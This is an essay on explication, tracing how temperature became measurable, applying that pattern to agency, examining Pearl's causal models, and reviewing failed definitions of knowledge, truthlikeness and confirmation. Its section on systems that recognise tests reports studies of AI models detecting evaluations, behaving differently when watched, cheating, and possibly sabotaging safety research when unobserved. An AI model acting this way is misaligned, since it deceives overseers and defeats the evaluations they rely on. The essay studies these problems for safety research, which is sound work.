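An ideal engine working between the steam point and the freezing point would turn 26.8 per cent of the heat it takes in into work. The freezing point is therefore 0.732 times the steam point. If we keep 100 degrees between them, the steam point must be 100/0.268, or about 373 degrees, and the freezing point about 273. In modern terms, the scale of 1848 is a logarithm of this later one, so it has no absolute zero.

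Nobody can build a perfectly reversible engine, so Thomson and Joule still had to connect the definition to a real thermometer. They forced gases through a porous plug. An ideal gas would come out at the same temperature, but air came out slightly cooler. From the amount of cooling, they could calculate how far an air thermometer deviates from the absolute scale. They measured the cooling with the kind of thermometer they wanted to correct, but the correction was small enough that a slight error in it hardly mattered, and they could in principle repeat the calculation with the corrected readings.

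Chang calls this pattern epistemic iteration. Investigators use a standard they know to be imperfect to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the original. The justification comes afterwards, from the success of the corrections. Touch gave people a reason to trust thermoscopes, which they then used to correct judgments made by touch. Thomson's theory drew on data from Regnault's air thermometers and was then used to correct air thermometers.

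### The same stages for agency

Someone who wanted to treat agency in this way could try the following candidates.

| Stage for temperature | Candidate for agency |
|---|---|
| Touch | People's judgement that a dog is more of an agent than a thermostat |
| Thermoscope | Tests that rank systems by how many obstacles they get round to reach the same result |
| Fixed points | A falling rock, and a program that plans perfectly for a known goal in a small simulated world |
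| Numerical scale | A score for how close a system's behaviour comes to the planner's |
| Regnault's test | A check that different versions of one test give the same system the same score |
| Absolute temperature | A theory that defines the score by an ideal agent, whatever the system is made of |

The first two stages are achievable for agency. Intuition can mislead us about agency much as touch can mislead us about temperature. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving triangles and a circle, and nearly all the viewers described the shapes as characters with motives. A behavioural test could correct such impressions, because a drawn triangle does not find another route when someone blocks its path. *Propensity Inference* (2026) takes a related approach to language models by measuring how their behaviour changes with their circumstances, such as whether anyone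 oversees their actions. Researchers have also proposed several formal measures of goal-directedness that might serve at the later stages.

The fixed points are harder to establish for agency. Everyone in the 1770s agreed that boiling water was hot and that its temperature was at least roughly constant, but people who study agency disagree about whether a thermostat belongs at the bottom of the scale or is already a simple agent. A perfect planner in one simulated world also may not be comparable with one in another.

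Measures of AI capability show why fixed points matter. The evaluator METR rates a model by its time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index with no such outside reference. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that this lets Epoch include more tests but makes the result harder to interpret. A scale of agency without fixed points would also be harder to interpret.

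Agency may also be more than one quantity. Before Joseph Black distinguished heat from temperature in the eighteenth century, people often confused the two, although a lukewarm bath holds more heat than a cup of boiling water. "Agency" could similarly cover how far ahead a system plans, how persistently it pursues a result and in how many kinds of situation it can do so. A chess program, for example, plans far ahead but only in chess. If these abilities don't increase together, a single number can't adequately measure agency. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for formal criteria for when a numerical scale meaningfully represents a construct such as agency.

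It isn't obvious which object has the property. Developers run the same language model with different tools and instructions, and *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that a test result holds only for the configuration the testers used.

For the last stage, the obvious counterpart to the ideal engine is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. But the weight AIXI gives each hypothesis depends on the choice of universal machine, whereas Carnot showed that an ideal engine's efficiency does not depend on its working substance. A theory of agency would need a comparable theorem showing that such choices do not matter.

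### Systems that recognise the test

A thermometer can change the temperature it measures. A cold one cools a small cup of tea, but physicists can calculate by how much. An AI system may change its behaviour because it recognises that someone is testing it, and there is no formula to correct for this. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) describes how the same record of good behaviour in a test fits several policies, or rules for how to act, that differ sharply outside the test.

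The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied how well models can tell a test from real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to re-create tasks from records of real coding sessions at the institute. They then showed models a real session and a simulated one and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

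When the simulated task offered a chance to sabotage AI safety research, however, the models could distinguish it from ordinary work, often citing the high stakes as their reason. Better simulation can remove clues in the environment, such as implausible replies from a tool, but these clues were in the task itself. A test for sabotage has to offer an opportunity for sabotage, which few models meet in ordinary use. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, but they acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

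Models also say, unprompted, that they might be in a test. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3 per cent of cases when it reasoned before acting, and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1 per cent. By December 2026 the rates could be far higher. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of episodes. A model that rarely mentions tests may still recognise them. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites the institute's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 could correctly identify 80 per cent of evaluations but disclosed its suspicion in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

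Recognising a test spoils the measurement only if the model then behaves differently, and the studies reviewed in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) give mixed evidence on whether models do. At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that telling models only that they were being tested made no significant difference. Telling them what was being tested did, and a wrong description made them do worse. All six models behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real use, so tests can understate a model's safety.

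Models can also mistake deployment for a test. After investigating a security incident during its own tests, UK AISI (2026) reports that some models produce text claiming they are in a simulation even when deployed. It therefore advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model suspected a test.

Regnault's method suggests checking for the problem by varying something that ought not to matter and seeing whether the reading changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which models tend to cheat and added one line that called it part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The rate of cheating fell from 57 to 53 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1, but from 34 to 7 per cent for its successor, Fable 5.2. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the results very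 tentative. The method also can't detect the problem in a model that is already sure it is being tested, because that model will behave the same with or without the line.

Mercury freezes at about −39°C, so a mercury thermometer is useless below that. In the 1830s Claude Pouillet measured mercury's freezing point with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which measures temperature electrically. They all gave about −40°C, and this agreement was a reason to trust them at temperatures too low for a mercury thermometer.

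Researchers can similarly supplement behavioural tests by reading a model's internal activity. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic did this for Mythos 5.2 and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction, and correcting for the effect requires knowing both. The effect is also harder to notice than frozen mercury, because a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test produces the same record as one that always behaves well.

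## How much of causation do Pearl's models capture?

In 1912 the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed dropping the concept of cause, whereas physicists had kept the concept of temperature while arguing about which thermometer to trust. Russell called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age" and argued that advanced sciences had stopped looking for causes. Astronomers, for example, have equations that relate the positions of the planets at different times without marking one position as the cause of another, and they can calculate backwards as easily as forwards.

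Doctors and governments can't take Russell's advice, because they need to know what will happen if they act. Judea Pearl's models, developed mainly in the 1990s, give an exact answer to that question once someone has stated which variables affect which. They have done less well with the everyday question of what caused a particular event.

### From regularities to diagrams

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that we never observe a cause producing its effect, only events of one kind regularly following events of another. But regular succession isn't enough for causation, because storms regularly follow falling barometer readings without being caused by them.

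In the twentieth century, Hans Reichenbach and Patrick Suppes tried to define causes by probabilities. In Suppes's 1970 version, an earlier event A is a candidate cause of B if P(B | A) > P(B). The candidate is spurious if a still earlier event C accounts for the connection, so that P(B | A, C) = P(B | C). A falling barometer makes a storm more probable, but not for someone who already knows that the air pressure has dropped. Choosing C is difficult because taking the wrong events into account can hide a real effect or create a false one.

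Scientists had meanwhile found ways to work with causes without defining them. In the 1920s the geneticist Sewall Wright drew diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, and used them to estimate how much heredity contributed to the coat patterns of guinea pigs. In 1923 the statistician Jerzy Neyman described a field trial by the yield each plot would have under each variety of crop, although the farmer sees only one of these yields per plot. In the 1970s Donald Rubin extended this idea of potential outcomes to non-experimental data. If Y(1) is a patient's outcome with a treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it, the effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes, but a randomised trial can estimate the average difference.

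### Seeing and doing

A structural causal model, as Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, define it, has three parts. The first is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. The second is an equation for each variable V,

V = f(parents of V, ε),

where the parents are the variables with arrows into V. The third is the noise terms ε, one for each variable, which are independent of one another.

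Pearl's do-operator represents an intervention. To work out the effect of do(X = x), we replace the equation for X with X = x, delete the arrows into X, and leave the other equations unchanged.

Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2026), in *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge*, give the example of smokers, who are more likely than other people to carry matches. Suppose that 200 people in 1,000 smoke, and that 160 of the smokers and 80 of the others carry matches. Then

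P(smokes | carries matches) = 160/240 ≈ 0.67.

If we hand matches to everybody, we override the equation for carrying matches, but the equation for smoking stays the same. So

P(smokes | do(carries matches)) = 0.2.

The table of 1,000 people doesn't contain the second number. A model in which the arrow runs from matches to smoking can reproduce the table exactly, and it predicts that two-thirds of the people we give matches to will smoke. To choose between the models, we need to know something about matches that isn't in the data.

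### The kidney stones

The best-known illustration comes from *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986), which compared ways of removing kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients, and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation, in 289 of 350. The result changes when we divide the patients by the size of their stones.

| | Open surgery (A) | Keyhole surgery (B) |
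|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better with both small and large stones but worse overall, a reversal called Simpson's paradox. Large stones are harder to treat, and 75 per cent of the patients who had open surgery had large stones, compared with 23 per cent of the others.

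*A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) uses a graph in which stone size affects both the choice of treatment and recovery. To estimate what would happen if every patient had the same operation, we weight each success rate by the share of all 700 patients who had stones of that size:

P(success | do(treatment)) = Σ P(success | treatment, size) P(size).

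There were 357 patients with small stones and 343 with large ones, so

A: 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730 ≈ 0.83,
B: 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688 ≈ 0.78.

The adjusted rates are almost exactly the overall rates with the treatments swapped.

The breakdown in *Eliminating confounder-induced bias in the statistics of intervention* (2023) complicates this textbook case. It lists the types of open surgery separately but omits ureterolithotomy, which removes stones from the tube below the kidney. The listed types account for 307 of the 350 open operations, and only 44 of these were for small stones, with 38 successes. The usual table must therefore include 43 ureterolithotomies, all successful and all counted as small stones. Without them, open surgery succeeded in 86 per cent of small-stone cases and keyhole surgery in 87 per cent, so open surgery no longer has an advantage for small stones. The adjusted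 rates become 79 per cent for open surgery and 77 per cent for keyhole surgery, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Stone size may not be the only confounder, meaning a variable that affects both the treatment and the outcome. *Confounding*, an online essay about the case, suggests that the availability of an experienced surgeon could be another, and that adjusting for it might reverse the conclusion again. The date of surgery could matter too. Steven Julious and Mark Mullee, writing in the *British Medical Journal* in 1994, described the study as a historical comparison, with open surgery from 1972 to 1980 and keyhole surgery from 1980 to 1985. The formula is correct if the graph is correct, but doing the calculation can't show whether the graph is missing a variable.

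### Which variables to adjust for

Pearl's back-door criterion specifies when the adjustment is valid. A set of variables Z is sufficient for estimating the effect of X on Y if

1. no variable in Z is an effect of X, and
2. Z blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X.

A path may run along arrows in either direction. Z blocks a path if it contains a variable on that path, unless two of the path's arrows point into that variable. A path with two such arrows, as in A → C ← B, is already blocked, and adjusting for C or one of its effects opens it. For example, if a college admits people who are either clever or athletic, the two traits will be negatively related among its students even if they are unrelated in the population.

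In the kidney-stone graph, the only back-door path is treatment ← size → recovery, and adjusting for size blocks it. Suppose the numbers in the table were the same, but the rows recorded heavy and light bleeding after the operation instead of large and small stones. Bleeding would be an effect of the treatment, so if nothing else affected both treatment and recovery, there would be no back-door path. The overall figures would then be the right ones to use and keyhole surgery the better choice, whereas the same numbers support the opposite decision when the rows record stone size.

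Some problems need more than the back-door criterion. Pearl (1995) gave three rules, the do-calculus, for rewriting expressions that contain do. Given the other terms in the expression, one may

1. add or drop an observation that is irrelevant to the outcome,
2. exchange an action for an observation if only the action's own effects connect it to the outcome, and
3. add or drop an action that doesn't affect the outcome.

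One checks each condition by deleting certain arrows from the graph and seeing whether any unblocked path remains. The kidney-stone formula takes three steps. By ordinary probability,

P(success | do(treatment)) = Σ P(success | do(treatment), size) P(size | do(treatment)).

An operation doesn't change how large the stone was beforehand, so by rule 3 the last factor is P(size). Among patients with stones of the same size, treatment is related to success only through its effects, so by rule 2 we can replace do(treatment) with the observed treatment.

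The rules can also deal with some confounders that nobody has measured. Suppose that a hidden gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, that smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, and that the gene doesn't affect the tar directly. We can then estimate the effect of smoking on tar, and the effect of tar on cancer after adjusting for smoking, and combine the two. If x is smoking, t is tar and y is cancer,

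P(y | do(x)) = Σₜ P(t | x) Σₓ′ P(y | x′, t) P(x′).

Pearl conjectured that his rules were complete, meaning that they can derive every causal effect that the graph and the observational data determine. Ilya Shpitser and Pearl proved this in 2006, and Huang and Valtorta (2012) gave an independent proof in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*. The proofs show where Pearl's explication stops working, and few explications have such clear limits. If the rules yield no formula for an effect, then there are two models with the same graph and observational data but different values for that effect, so collecting more data of the same kind won't help.

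The result doesn't extend to every mixture of data. Kivva and colleagues found that nobody had defined completeness for the general case, so they wrote a definition and confirmed that the earlier proofs satisfy it. They then constructed a counterexample with four observed variables. Three tables, each covering two variables, determine the joint probabilities of another pair, but the rules can't derive those probabilities.

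All of this takes the graph as given. Data can rule out some graphs, the result Muehlhauser cited as a success. If A and C are related but become independent once we know B, then A → C alone cannot be right. But A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all fit that pattern. Only A → B ← C predicts something different, namely that A and C are independent until we take B into account. These inferences also assume that no effects happen to cancel out, and that either no hidden variable affects two of the others or the method allows for one. People usually have to use experiments or what they already know to choose among the remaining graphs.

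### No causes in, no causes out

Hume and Suppes wanted to define causation in noncausal terms, and Pearl's models don't do this. The arrows already mean "causes", and "intervention" is a causal term too. James Woodward, the leading philosopher of the interventionist view, sets out conditions for an intervention that are themselves causal. He requires that an intervention on X change X, affect Y only through X, and be independent of Y's other causes.

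Woodward replies that the circle isn't vicious. To check whether a coin toss is a good way of assigning a drug, we need to know that the coin doesn't affect recovery except through the drug, but we needn't already know whether the drug affects recovery. This is a good reply if the aim is to find out about causes, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what causation consists of. In Carnap's terms, the models explicate "what would happen if we did X?" and leave "cause" itself largely undefined.

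The philosopher Nancy Cartwright, whose slogan was "no causes in, no causes out", also disputes what the models assume about the world. In one of her examples, a factory's process works 80 per cent of the time. When it works, it produces both a chemical and a pollutant, and otherwise it produces neither. The obvious graph has an arrow from running the process to each product. If the two products' noise terms are independent, both products should appear in 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, of the runs. They appear together in 80 per cent, although neither causes the other.

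Woodward and Daniel Hausman defend the assumption of independent noise. An interventionist can add a variable for whether the reaction took place, and the model then gives the right answer. Cartwright objects that if the process is truly random, such a variable may not exist. Outside quantum physics, it seems reasonable to suspect that a model with this problem has left something out. That makes the assumption a good working rule, but not part of what "cause" means.

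She also objects to the assumption that one equation can be replaced without changing the others. The shape of a carburettor's chamber enters into several equations, so an engineer who alters the chamber changes all of them. Interventionists answer that do(X = x) sets the value of a variable, such as the amount of fuel in the chamber, and needn't involve rebuilding anything. It only has to make sense to suppose that the value is different. This answer preserves the definition, but it moves interventions further from anything an engineer could carry out.

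Standard models also exclude loops, in which variables are causes of each other. Rückschloß and Weitkämper give the example of Anna and Kilian, who are drinking tea when the doorbell rings. Each will answer the door if the other doesn't. The equations "Anna answers = Kilian doesn't" and "Kilian answers = Anna doesn't" have two solutions, and Rückschloß and Weitkämper propose a different semantics in which each solution has a probability of one half. Economists and biologists often encounter such feedback, and can sometimes remove it by treating a variable at different times as different variables.

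### Who broke the bottle?

The models discussed so far describe general effects, such as what an operation does for patients. Actual causation is about particular events, such as whether this operation caused this patient's recovery. The law often uses a "but-for" test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) uses a well-known case to show where this test fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so her throw fails the test, although she plainly broke the bottle.

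Joseph Halpern and Pearl published a definition in 2001 that applied the test in altered circumstances, such as Billy not throwing. They had to restrict which alterations the definition allowed so that it wouldn't count Billy's throw as a cause too. Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample in 2003, so Halpern and Pearl changed the restriction in 2005. Other philosophers then found counterexamples to the new version.

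Halpern's 2015 definition is simpler. One may hold any variables fixed, but only at the values they actually had. The model needs variables for whether each rock hits:

Suzy hits = Suzy throws,
Billy hits = Billy throws and Suzy doesn't hit,
bottle breaks = Suzy hits or Billy hits.

Billy's rock didn't actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and suppose that Suzy doesn't throw, neither rock hits and the bottle doesn't shatter, so her throw is a cause. If we suppose instead that Billy doesn't throw, Suzy's rock still hits, and the bottle shatters whichever other variables we hold at their actual values, so his throw is not a cause.

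Whether the definition counts something as a cause depends on which variables the model includes. A model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke treats Suzy and Billy alike, so it can't single out Suzy's throw as the cause. The definition also gives an awkward answer when lightning and an arsonist's match are each enough to burn down a forest, because it counts the two together as a cause but neither one alone. Halpern suggests that what people call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause in his sense.

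Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, reports that dozens of papers try to improve on Pearl's original definition of 2000, which everyone now rejects. Beckers thinks that fitting definitions to examples will never produce agreement, because there are too many examples and even more intuitions about them. The paper instead starts from the principle that a cause is a necessary part of a sufficient set of conditions. But "sufficient" can be made exact in six ways and "necessary" in two, which gives twelve more definitions. One of these is equivalent to Halpern's, and Beckers prefers another. In separate work, Beckers has proposed a simpler definition.

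Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition is the right one, and that the most one can do is show that it is useful. Carnap would have agreed, but these definitions are judged mostly by how well they reproduce people's verdicts about examples such as thrown rocks and forest fires, which tests their similarity to the ordinary concept. All three Halpern–Pearl definitions count an event as a cause whenever it passes the but-for test, so they differ only in harder cases, where people's verdicts also differ.

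### Did philosophy become engineering?

Muehlhauser's account of causation, in which philosophy became mathematics and then engineering, gets the order partly wrong. Researchers could measure causal effects well before Pearl. They didn't need a definition of "cause" to run the 1948 British trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, often called the first modern randomised trial. In that trial, 38 of the 55 patients who received streptomycin improved, compared with 17 of the 52 who had only bed rest. Randomisation removed the influence of a patient's condition on the choice of treatment, as Pearl's do-operator does in a causal model.

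Pearl's graphs matter most where people can't run randomised experiments, and mistakes there can be large. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) analyses records of a job training programme. A simple comparison suggests that the programme reduced participants' annual earnings by about $8,500. Adjusting for recorded differences between participants and non-participants suggests that it raised them by about $1,070. The graph determines which differences to adjust for.

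The same textbook says that about ten years earlier, many leading statisticians were still sceptical of the foundations of causal inference, and few universities taught it. Medical researchers, social scientists and technology companies now use it widely. This is good evidence that exact concepts of causation became useful, but much of the credit belongs to people other than Pearl. The textbook is based on potential outcomes rather than graphs. Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens, who shared the 2021 Nobel prize in economics for work on causal inference, also relied mainly on potential outcomes. Pearl's approach has been more influential in computer science and epidemiology.

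The two frameworks give the same causal effects when their assumptions match, and researchers can test both against randomised trials. Definitions of actual causation have no such test, which may be why researchers keep proposing new ones. Researchers can test a definition of agency based on causal models if it predicts how an AI system's behaviour will change when they alter its circumstances. If the definition mainly serves to decide whether a thermostat is an agent, they can check it only against people's intuitions.

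## Which attempts at precision failed or stalled?

Knowledge, closeness to the truth, empirical meaningfulness and degree of confirmation are four well-documented cases in which an attempt at precision failed or stalled. Philosophers have been revising the definition of knowledge for sixty years without producing one that most of them accept. They have revised the definition of actual causation in much the same way.

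### Knowledge

In the 1950s A. J. Ayer and Roderick Chisholm each proposed, in slightly different terms, that a person knows something if it is true, they believe it and they are justified in believing it. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, refuted this definition in three pages. In one of his examples, Smith and Jones apply for the same job. The company's president tells Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. Smith's belief is true and justified, but he doesn't know it, because he based it on the coins in Jones's pocket.

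The example assumes only that people can be justified in believing something false, and that they are justified in believing what they correctly deduce from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives much older examples. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described people who mistake a mirage for water and then find real water under a rock at the same spot. But it was Gettier's paper that led philosophers to look for a further condition for knowledge, or a replacement for justification.

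| Proposed condition | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| The belief does not rest on a false one | James sees a perfect robot dog in a field and believes there is a dog there. A real dog is hidden nearby. |
| A reliable process produced the belief | Henry sees a barn. It is the only real one in a county full of convincing façades. |
| The person would not hold the belief if it were false | In the same county, all façades are green and all real barns red. Henry's belief that he sees a red barn passes, but his belief that he sees a barn may not. |
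| The belief could not easily have been false | A guest gets correct directions to a party. He would have got false ones in the costume he nearly wore, yet he seems to know the way. |

In 1994 Linda Zagzebski gave a general method for refuting definitions of knowledge that add a condition to justified true belief. The method works whenever a justified belief can meet the added condition and still be false. It starts with such a false belief and changes the story so that the belief is true by luck. For example, Mary sees her husband's brother in the living room and takes him for her husband. If her husband is also in the room, out of sight, her belief that he is there is true, but she still doesn't know it. To avoid such counterexamples, a condition has to guarantee truth by itself or rule out luck directly, and nobody has said what kind of luck matters without raising further problems.

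Timothy Williamson concluded that knowledge cannot be defined in simpler terms, and used the concept to explain others, such as evidence. According to the encyclopedia, few interesting concepts have been successfully analyzed in this way. But philosophers were attempting something harder than explication, because they wanted a definition that agreed with the ordinary concept in every possible case, whereas Carnap allowed considerable differences. The cryptographers' definition of knowledge would fail Gettier's test badly, but it works because they needed it for a particular job. Edward Craig came closer to Carnap's method in 1990. He asked what people use the concept of knowledge for, answered that they use it to pick out reliable informants, and accepted that his account would have counterexamples.

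### Closeness to the truth

Physicists replaced Newton's theory of gravity with Einstein's, which may turn out to be false too. We can call this progress towards the truth only if we can say that one false theory is closer to the truth than another. *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson, 2016) quotes Karl Popper, who wanted to be able to say such things "without fear of talking nonsense". Soares later used "deconfusion" to mean very nearly this ability to discuss a topic without talking nonsense.

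In 1963 Popper proposed a definition based on what a theory implies. Let A_T be the set of true consequences of a theory A, and A_F the set of false ones. Then B is closer to the truth than A if

A_T ⊆ B_T and B_F ⊆ A_F,

and at least one of the two pairs of sets is not equal. In other words, B gains truths without gaining falsehoods, or loses falsehoods without losing truths.

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that no false theory is closer to the truth than any other false theory under this definition. Suppose that A and B are both false, and that B has a true consequence t that A lacks. Since B is false, it also has some false consequence f. Then "t and f" is a false consequence of B that A lacks, since A doesn't imply t.

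Suppose instead that B avoids a false consequence f of A. B still has some false consequence g. The statement "if g then f" counts as true in logic, because g is false. A implies this statement because A implies f. B doesn't imply it, because B implies g and would then have to imply f as well. So A has a true consequence that B lacks.

For example, "there are nine planets" is false. If we add the truth that Jupiter is the largest, we also add the falsehood "there are nine planets and Jupiter is the largest". The result means that the definition fails at its purpose, which was to compare false theories.

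The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) points out a flaw in measuring a theory's closeness to the truth by its true consequences alone, as Popper was tempted to do. Any false theory could then be improved by adding any claim to it. "There are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "there are nine planets", since it implies everything the shorter theory does and more.

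Later philosophers tried to measure how closely the situation a theory describes resembles the real one. Suppose it is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of "cold, rainy, windy" has one mistake, and "cold, dry, still" has three. Miller objected that the count depends on the vocabulary. Call the weather Minnesotan if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and Arizonan if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. The real weather is then hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The first forecast becomes "cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan", which has three mistakes. The second becomes "cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan", which has one. Almost everyone prefers the ordinary vocabulary, but it is hard to give a reason that doesn't already assume which descriptions are alike.

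By 1982 Popper had admitted that his definition of closeness to the truth failed, and decided that he could talk sensibly about the idea without one. Johansson defends this view. People compared the wealth of countries before economists had figures for national income, and they still need the informal concept to judge whether income per head is a better measure than the United Nations' index of human development. This seems right, and it suggests that deconfusion need not end in a definition. But without a definition, people have no help in hard cases, where informal judgements conflict.

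### Empirical meaningfulness

In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), Ayer wanted a test that would admit the statements of science and exclude metaphysical ones such as "the Absolute is perfect". He proposed that a statement is meaningful if, together with other premises, it implies an observation that those premises don't imply alone. This test admits every statement, including "the Absolute is perfect", which together with the premise "if the Absolute is perfect, the lamp is on" implies that the lamp is on. That premise doesn't imply this alone.

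In the second edition of 1946, Ayer therefore restricted the extra premises. A statement is directly verifiable if it is an observation statement, or if together with observation statements it implies another observation statement that the others don't imply alone. It is indirectly verifiable if together with other premises it implies a directly verifiable statement that those premises don't imply alone. Each of those premises must itself be verifiable or true by definition.

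In 1949 Alonzo Church showed that this still excludes almost nothing. Take three observation statements, none of which follows from another: K, the kettle is hot; L, the lamp is on; and D, the door is shut. Let S be any statement at all, and let M be

(not K, and L) or (D, and not S).

If M and K are both true, the first half of M is false, so the second half must be true and the door is shut. M and K therefore imply D, which makes M directly verifiable. If M and S are both true, the second half of M is false, so the first half must be true and the lamp is on. M and S therefore imply L, which makes S indirectly verifiable.

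S fails the test only if M implies L on its own. But then "D, and not S" must also imply L, so "not S" is directly verifiable. Either way, S or its denial passes the test, even if S is about the Absolute.

Other philosophers revised the criterion and critics refuted the revisions, until most people lost interest. In *Criteria of Empirical Significance*, Lutz (2012) calls such criteria a main reason for the bad reputation of logical empiricism, the movement Carnap belonged to. Lutz suspected that a criterion suggested by the philosopher David Lewis was equivalent to one by the Polish logician Marian Przełęcki. This was correct, and many other criteria also proved to be equivalent or closely related.

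This is a kind of convergence, but it came after most philosophers had given up on the project. Lutz treats the work as explication and refuses to defend a definition by intuition. When Lutz argued that one definition of "testable" makes intelligent design testable in certain circumstances, people objected that nobody would say so. Lutz answered that the ordinary concept isn't clear enough to decide such cases. Ayer's criterion failed, but the wider attempt to make empirical meaningfulness precise may not have.

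### Degree of confirmation

Carnap spent most of his time from 1942 until his death in 1970 on inductive logic. In 1950 he was still looking for a single function that would give the degree to which any evidence supports any hypothesis. The motivation for his first candidate, c*, is easiest to see with four balls, each black or white. If all 16 possible arrangements are equally probable, the fourth ball is still black with probability 1/2 after we have seen that the other three are black.

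Carnap instead gave equal probability to each possible number of black balls, from none to four, and divided it evenly among the arrangements with that number. "All black" is a single arrangement and gets 1/5. "Three black and one white" covers four arrangements, which get 1/20 each. After three black balls, the probability that the fourth is black is

(1/5) / (1/5 + 1/20) = 4/5.

In general, if s of n observed things have a property, the probability that the next one has it is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace had derived in the eighteenth century. Carnap later treated it as one of infinitely many rules of the form

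(s + λγ) / (n + λ),

where γ is the probability before any evidence and λ determines how slowly one learns. Laplace's rule has γ = 1/2 and λ = 2. Carnap concluded that λ should be either 1 or 2, and Maher (2010), in *Explication of Inductive Probability*, argues for 2.

These rules give a law of nature probability 0 if it covers infinitely many things, however many confirming cases we have seen. After 1,000 black ravens, for example, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1,001/(1,001 + m) that the next m ravens are all black. This is about 1/2 for the next 1,000 ravens and shrinks towards zero as m grows. Carnap replied that we should judge a law by the probability that it holds in the next instance. Jaakko Hintikka and others later fixed the problem by changing the system so that laws could have a positive probability.

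Nelson Goodman raised a deeper objection. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before 2100, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. The formula therefore supports the prediction that the first emerald examined in 2100 will be grue, and so blue, as strongly as the prediction that it will be green. Carnap answered that the basic properties must all belong to one type, such as colour, whereas "grue" mixes colour with time. He admitted that the concept of a type needed further clarification. Maher thinks Carnap's examples are clear enough for readers of good will. They probably are, but the exact formula then relies on an informal judgement about which properties to put into it, much as measures of closeness to the truth do.

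In 1963 Hilary Putnam proved that no computable method of this kind can learn every computable pattern. One way to show this is to build a sequence in which each item is the outcome to which the method gives a lower probability. Since the method is computable, so is the sequence, but the method never gives the true next item a probability above 1/2. For c*, if ties go to black, the sequence alternates between black and white. c* never learns this simple pattern, because it counts the balls and ignores their order.

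Carnap conceded that a method might have to depend on which hypotheses scientists have proposed. Tom Sterkenburg argued in 2018 that the programme survives if we treat Carnap's functions as products of a general Bayesian design, each of which works only where its assumptions hold. This defence is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the hope of one method for everything.

Putnam also set two conditions for an inductive logic: its language should be rich enough for science, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove that these conditions conflict even for the language of arithmetic. If every truth of arithmetic gets probability 1, no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities, so no program can compute them. Mercier and colleagues then tried requiring probability 1 only for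 statements provable from the standard axioms.

This still doesn't make the probabilities computable. If they were, a program could take each sentence of arithmetic in turn and keep either it or its negation, so that the sentences kept so far always have a positive probability together. The result would be a consistent theory that decides every question of arithmetic, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out such a program. At best, a program's guesses can eventually settle on the right probability, without any sign of how close they are. Mercier and colleagues consider this useless for finite beings.

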